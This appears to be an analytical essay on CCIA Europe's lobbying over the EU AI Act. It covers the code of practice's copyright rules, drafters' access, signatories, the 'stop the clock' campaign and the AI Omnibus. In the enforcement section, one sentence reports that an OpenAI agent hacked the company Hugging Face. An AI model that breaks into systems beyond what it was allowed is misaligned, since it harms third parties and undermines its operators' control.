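In July de Champris said that the copyright section had "worsened" and listed three "new disproportionate measures": complaint handling, requirements for search engines, and vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms. He had a point about complaints, since Article 53 does not require a procedure for them, but the third draft had already included one. Rightsholders had dismissed it as "an empty gesture" because providers did not have to resolve any complaints. The final version commits signatories to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

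Other changes favoured the industry. The second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from third parties. The third only required providers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them, and the final text omits this measure. The experts also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, documents the changes from the second draft to the third.

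These concessions angered rightsholders. On 28 March 2025, 38 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers wrote that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". One was IFPI, which represents the worldwide recording industry, Friedlaender's former field. In IMPALA's *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), they objected that robots.txt was the only opt-out providers had to recognise, and that the draft no longer required companies to disclose whether they respected opt-outs. They also argued that "reasonable efforts" were not enough because copyright law requires companies to comply.

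However, the code cannot change copyright law. According to Recital 108, the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright, so a rightsholder can still sue a signatory that made reasonable efforts and infringed anyway. The missing disclosure was the more serious problem, because a writer who cannot find out whether a company used her book has little evidence for a lawsuit.

### Are signatories worse off?

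De Champris also said in July that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". The European Commission's account of how it treats the two groups suggests the opposite. Its *General FAQ* says the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code. The AI Office said it would presume good faith if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing.

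A company that does not sign the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when setting fines. Bertuzzi (2025) therefore expected signatories to face smaller fines and less scrutiny (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

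The claim makes more sense if it refers to the work involved. A signatory promises to hire outside evaluators and handle copyright complaints, while a company that refuses may be able to satisfy the Act without doing either. Refusing also carried little financial risk at first, because the Commission could not fine GPAI providers until August 2026. But the gap analysis reduces the advantage of not signing, because the AI Office can ask a company that has not signed why it does less than the code requires. CCIA Europe's complaints about the code's scope therefore matter even to companies that reject it.

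Signing the code probably means more work on the models themselves and less trouble with the regulator. Whether that is a disadvantage depends on the company, and signatories that regret joining can withdraw.

### Who had access to the drafters

CCIA Europe complained that the drafting was rushed and the mix of participants badly balanced. In December it said that participants had ten days to comment on the first draft, and that it was unclear how the experts had considered hundreds of responses within two weeks. In October it had pointed out that GPAI providers made up only 5 per cent of the participants. It thought this was at odds with the Act, under which providers should "participate in the drawing-up" of codes while others only "may support" the process.

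Under the AI Act, the AI Office "may invite" providers to participate (Taylor Wessing, 2025), and Recital 116 says that codes should take account of "a diverse set of perspectives". The Act gives providers a more direct role than other groups but does not promise them any particular share of the seats.

The share of seats is also a poor measure of influence. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the working group chairs had held separate workshops for model providers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend. Sources told the two groups that participants never received the workshop minutes, despite a promise to share them.

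In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool called Slido and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

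The two groups based their report on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers. In papers for EU governments, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk for providers to consider. The code's third draft made it optional. This is good evidence that the companies coordinated and that the drafters moved toward their position, but it does not prove that the papers caused the change. The report does not mention CCIA Europe.

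Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He told Euronews that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, suggesting that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society, but the Office included it anyway while giving providers direct access.

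Both sides agreed that the process was too fast. The European Writers' Council called it a "rushed procedure" in a private complaint to the Commission. The fast pace probably hurt such groups more than it hurt CCIA Europe's largest members, because many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

In July a group of MEPs also protested, including Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They wrote that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk, and that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. The MEPs thought the drafters had overridden the legislators' decisions in the companies' favour, whereas CCIA Europe had accused the drafters of overriding them in order to burden companies.

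Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also criticised the consultants who supported the AI Office, as Padova had done for different reasons. On 4 June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the two groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had helped Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant at French companies, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. This gave the consultants some influence over what the experts read, but not over the text the experts wrote. Neither the Ombudsman nor the two groups appear to have announced a result.

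A different complaint did lead to an inquiry. An MEP had said that the code seemed to exempt providers, in some circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date. The Ombudsman opened the case on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission for an explanation, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the MEP is right, the code requires less than the Act on this point, whereas CCIA Europe had always complained that the code went beyond the Act.

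### Who signed, and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission named 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as Kroet (2025) reported. By September 2026 its list had 21 names. Most of the firms no longer listed were little known, and all the large developers remained. The list also included OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

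CCIA's members split over whether to sign the code. Amazon and Google signed, as did Microsoft, which *Biggest Tech Associations Representing Digital Companies* (2021) lists as a CCIA member. Google's Kent Walker said at the time that the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, spoke of "over-reach" that would "throttle" advanced models in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes both men. Apple, another member, is not on the list of signatories, although it was reportedly invited to the providers' workshops.

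De Champris's warning that developers might stay away from the Code came true for Meta and in part for xAI, but not for most of the industry. The concessions between drafts may have helped. Benifei thought they left companies with "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers as heavily as the Act allows for high-risk systems. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information, covering safety, security and copyright, to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

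The Commission now also faces pressure to do more. Shortly before enforcement began, an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that Europe had met the intrusion with "silence", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. CCIA Europe does not appear to have commented publicly on the enforcement of the GPAI rules since August. The first request in its January *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was for "more realistic compliance deadlines".

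## The call to stop the clock and the AI Omnibus

CCIA Europe began asking for more time before the Code of Practice was finished. On 5 June 2025 it told the Commission that companies needed "a reasonable compliance window", as Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Three weeks later it asked Europe's political leaders to stop the clock on the AI Act.

### The call of 26 June 2025

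EU heads of state and government met in Brussels that day to discuss competitiveness. The first duties for GPAI models were due to apply on 2 August, just over five weeks later, and neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines had appeared. CCIA Europe urged the leaders to instruct the Commission to postpone implementation "until all missing elements are in place". It named no end date, so the pause would last as long as the necessary standards were missing or late.

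Friedlaender said Europe "cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake" and needed a pause to get the Act right. De Champris wanted the Commission to "pause and simplify".

The association also warned that a rushed start would endanger "the Commission's projected €3.4 trillion boost from AI" by 2030. The Commission does not appear to have published such a projection. The same figure appears in a study by the research firm Strand Partners for Amazon Web Services, part of a CCIA member company. According to Amazon's *AI adoption forecast to unleash €600 billion growth in Europe's economy*, €3.4 trillion is the estimated effect of all technology adoption by 2030, and AI accounts for €600 billion of it. Brown and Katanich (2024), in *The Big Question*, reported the €600 billion figure almost a year before CCIA Europe's call.

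Digital Watch's *EU firms embrace AI, paving the way for ‘Digital Decade’ goals* also credits the study to the wrong body, attributing both figures to "the EU". If CCIA Europe made the same mistake, it presented research commissioned by one of its members as an official forecast and overstated AI's part in it almost sixfold.

The study contains better evidence for the association's argument. In its survey, 21 per cent of European businesses named compliance and legal uncertainty as a significant barrier to adopting digital technology, as did 45 per cent of those already using several AI technologies. But 61 per cent said that a lack of digital skills affected their performance, and a pause would not fix that shortage.

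### Other calls for delay, and the Commission's answer

Several governments had already raised the idea. At a ministers' meeting on 5 June, Poland suggested a possible pause, and Jan Kavalirek, a Czech deputy minister, wanted a two-year postponement of every part of the Act not yet in place. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López, disagreed. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said she would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late.

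Agence Europe reported that the idea was also gaining support in Germany. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, and the US Chamber of Commerce called for a pause too. CCIA Europe was therefore joining a campaign that had backing inside governments and a sympathetic hearing from the responsible commissioner.

A group of companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral AI, made a similar request in an open letter. They wanted a two-year delay and no enforcement until practical standards and guidance were in place. Some reports list CCIA Europe among the signatories, but IAPP treats its lobbying as a separate effort. The distinction matters because the letter showed that European companies also wanted a delay, whereas CCIA Europe's best-known members are American.

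The Commission refused on 4 July. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, adding that the Commission had to respect the deadlines in the law. But another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the simplification package planned for later that year.

The law supported Regnier's position. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the MEP Axel Voss, pointed out that any change to the Act would have to go through the legislative process again. Parliament and the Council could hardly have completed that in five weeks. When they did change the dates, it took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to the new law's entry into force. The leaders CCIA Europe addressed therefore could not realistically have delivered the delay it asked for on the GPAI duties due on 2 August.

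### Did the missing guidance justify a pause?

CCIA Europe's call combined two problems that affected different companies at different times. GPAI providers got the code and guidelines only in July, which left them very little time to hire outside evaluators or set up a complaints procedure. But they had a year before the Commission could fine them, so the case for postponing their duties was fairly weak.

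The case for delay was much stronger for high-risk systems, whose makers were waiting for harmonised standards. Their first deadline was still 13 months away in June 2025, but the standards remained unfinished in May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk deadlines, lists late standards and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons. It did not change the GPAI dates.

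Critics answered that a delay would harm the public. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said it would suit companies that wanted less regulation overall and could expose consumers to harmful products. Job applicants assessed by a hiring tool, for example, would wait longer for the Act's checks on data quality and human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later wrote that companies could go on releasing risky systems "without any safeguards". This is an exaggeration, because data protection, equality and product safety laws still apply. But a rejected applicant often has to discover discrimination before she can use equality law against it, whereas the Act is supposed to make companies look for it first.

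Some of the effect of a delay is permanent. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin to apply. Under the original timetable, a company launching a hiring tool in November 2027 would have had to comply at once. Now it can sell the tool indefinitely without meeting those duties, provided it leaves the design largely unchanged. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Many software companies will lose the exemption when they update their products, but the rule gives them a reason to launch early and postpone major changes.

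Delay also rewards companies that did not prepare, because a firm that had hired compliance staff for August 2026 paid for them earlier than a rival that had waited. An open-ended pause would have made this worse, since companies' own experts help write the standards and would have had less reason to finish them. Virkkunen complained that the discussion itself had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process.

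Not all sceptics rejected a delay outright. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara found one acceptable but feared that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long. Zenner said his office had warned during the trilogues that the deadlines were too short, yet he thought the EU would look weak if it gave in at the first sign of opposition. Their position seems the most convincing. A limited delay for high-risk systems was justified, but CCIA Europe had asked for much more.

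### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's refusal, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus. The proposal would postpone the high-risk duties by up to 16 months for uses listed in Annex III, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and by up to a year for products under Annex I, to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The duties could also begin earlier. If the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, companies would have six months to comply for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. For example, a decision on 1 December 2026 would have moved the start date for hiring tools forward to June 2027.

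CCIA Europe responded the same day in *Digital Omnibus* (2025). Alexandre Roure, Friedlaender's deputy, called the wider package, which included the AI Omnibus, "a promising first step" but said that significant gaps in the AI Act remained. The association welcomed the more realistic timelines but complained that six to 12 months might be too short. It also regretted that the Commission had not raised the "outdated" compute threshold for models with systemic risk or changed how the Act's copyright rules apply outside the EU.

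In January 2026 CCIA Europe made eight recommendations in *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), its position paper on the proposal. The first was to abolish the variable start and keep only the two latest dates. This was a change from 2025, when the association had wanted the deadlines to depend on when standards and guidance became available. The Commission had now proposed such a link, though with less time than the association wanted. Fixed dates let companies plan, but don't protect them if the standards are late again.

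### What CCIA Europe asked for and what it got

The table compares eight of the association's requests with the proposal and the adopted law. Most come from the January paper, but the request for a higher compute threshold dates from November 2025 and the complaint about registration dates from May 2026.

| CCIA Europe's position | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same dates at the latest, but possibly earlier | Fixed dates, as requested |
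| 12-month grace period for labelling AI output, for new and existing systems | Six months, for marking by existing systems only | Four months, for marking by existing systems only |
| End to registration of systems deemed not high-risk | Abolish registration | Registration kept, with a shorter form |
| Relief for companies of every size | Extend relief for small firms to "small mid-caps" | Some relief extended to small mid-caps, none to larger companies |
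| Higher compute threshold for systemic risk | No change | No change |
| No enforceable duty on companies to promote AI literacy | Give the task to the Commission and member states | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in any AI system | Allow, with conditions | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to count under the AI Act | Not included | Included for cybersecurity requirements |

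CCIA Europe won on the point it had put first. It had also asked lawmakers to confirm that systems launched before the new dates would benefit from the delay, and the revised Article 111 confirms this. It gained less on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, because the AI Omnibus only repeats a rule already in that law.

The final rules on labelling were worse for CCIA Europe than the Commission's original proposal. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark output in a form that machines can detect, and Article 50(4) requires disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text. CCIA Europe argued that companies needed a year to comply because the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code on marking would arrive only shortly before August 2026. It also wanted to postpone the marking of text until effective methods existed, and to exempt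 computer code. Lawmakers accepted none of these requests. They gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December, while Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that newer systems must comply from 2 August. The guidelines have since appeared, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and a voluntary code on marking now exists.

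The association's technical objection is reasonable, since rewriting a text can remove a hidden watermark. Its request for a one-year grace period for every new system is harder to justify, because a company that hasn't launched its product can delay the launch until the product complies.

Providers must register systems that they have exempted under Article 6(3), such as the tool that only sorts university applications by level. The Commission proposed to abolish this requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it because they considered it important for supervision and public accountability. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons for the exemption or list the countries where they offer the system. Authorities can still find the system in the database and ask for the assessment that the provider must document, but the public learns less about why the provider thinks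 the exemption applies.

CCIA Europe repeated Friedlaender's 2023 objection to "asymmetric" rules when it demanded equal relief, this time calling company size a "deeply flawed" proxy for risk. But the relief mainly reflects the cost of compliance. Technical documentation takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget, so the law lets small firms and small mid-caps use a simplified form, though they must still meet the same safety requirements.

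The law also limits fines for small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Their maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is now €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. For large companies, the maximum is still the higher figure. If lawmakers had extended the lower limit to all companies, as CCIA Europe wished, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €100 billion would have fallen from €3 billion to €15 million, a trivial penalty for the association's largest members.

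The compute threshold stayed at 10²⁵ operations. CCIA Europe has some grounds for calling it outdated, because as training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer among the most advanced. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute, which is an argument against raising the threshold. The Commission can still change it without a new law, so CCIA Europe may still get the change it wants.

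### The complaint of missed opportunities

The negotiators reached their deal in May 2026. In *AI Omnibus*, a press release issued that day, CCIA Europe called the high-risk delay "the bare minimum" and accused the negotiators of rejecting simplification that the Commission had proposed. De Champris was disappointed to see "so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results". The association singled out the registration requirement and the missing 12-month grace period, and said that developers would have "almost no time" to comply with the labelling rules by 2 August. This was fair for new systems, but existing ones got four more months to mark their output.

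"So few results" understates what the industry obtained, because a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems is a large change to a law that had been in force for less than two years. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, shares some of the disappointment. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has mostly just gained time. She is right about the content of the duties, since the delay leaves most of them as they were.

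Some changes also made the law stricter. Negotiators added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026. The AI Office gained exclusive power to supervise many systems that companies build on their own GPAI models. CCIA Europe had welcomed that centralisation in January, though it wanted to let providers choose who carried out their conformity assessments.

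The EU published the AI Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the original high-risk deadline. In January, CCIA Europe had suggested separating the new dates from the rest of the package if talks dragged on. This was sensible advice, given how close the regulation came to missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry thought the EU's wider deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

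### Did the Commission copy the lobbyists?

In a January 2026 comparison, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to trace the industry's influence on the Commission's proposal by setting quotations from lobby papers beside each proposed change. The part on the AI Act covers registration, the delay and the use of sensitive data to correct bias.

In their analysis, the two groups concluded that the campaign had "clearly paid off", but they quoted CCIA only on the delay. In its submission to the Commission, CCIA had called it "the first priority" to postpone the Act until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope asked for the same interval for high-risk systems, and Meta wanted a pause in implementation and enforcement. The quotations on registration come from DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, and those on bias from Google and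 another trade association. The Business and Human Rights Centre recorded that CCIA refused to comment, which neither confirms nor refutes the analysis.

The Commission's proposal only partly matches the delay CCIA Europe asked for. The Commission offered 12 months after its decision for Annex I products, but only six for Annex III systems, and it gave GPAI providers no general postponement. The match also does not show that one text caused the other. Standards were visibly late, and the Polish and Czech governments had also asked for more time, so the Commission could have proposed a delay even if CCIA Europe had never written to it. The two groups themselves also point to American pressure.

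The method also favours finding influence. The researchers started from the Commission's proposal, so they were bound to notice successful requests more than failed ones. For instance, CCIA Europe asked for a higher compute threshold, which the proposal does not include. A fair test would count all the requests in the lobby papers, how many of them the Commission adopted, and how many of the adopted ones had not also come from governments or small businesses.

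The proposal to abolish registration is stronger evidence of influence than the delay, because late standards explain only the delay and DOT Europe had asked for almost exactly this change to registration. But the Commission was also looking for paperwork to cut, and might have chosen this requirement without being lobbied. Dated drafts or internal correspondence could settle this by showing that officials changed the text after a lobbyist's request.
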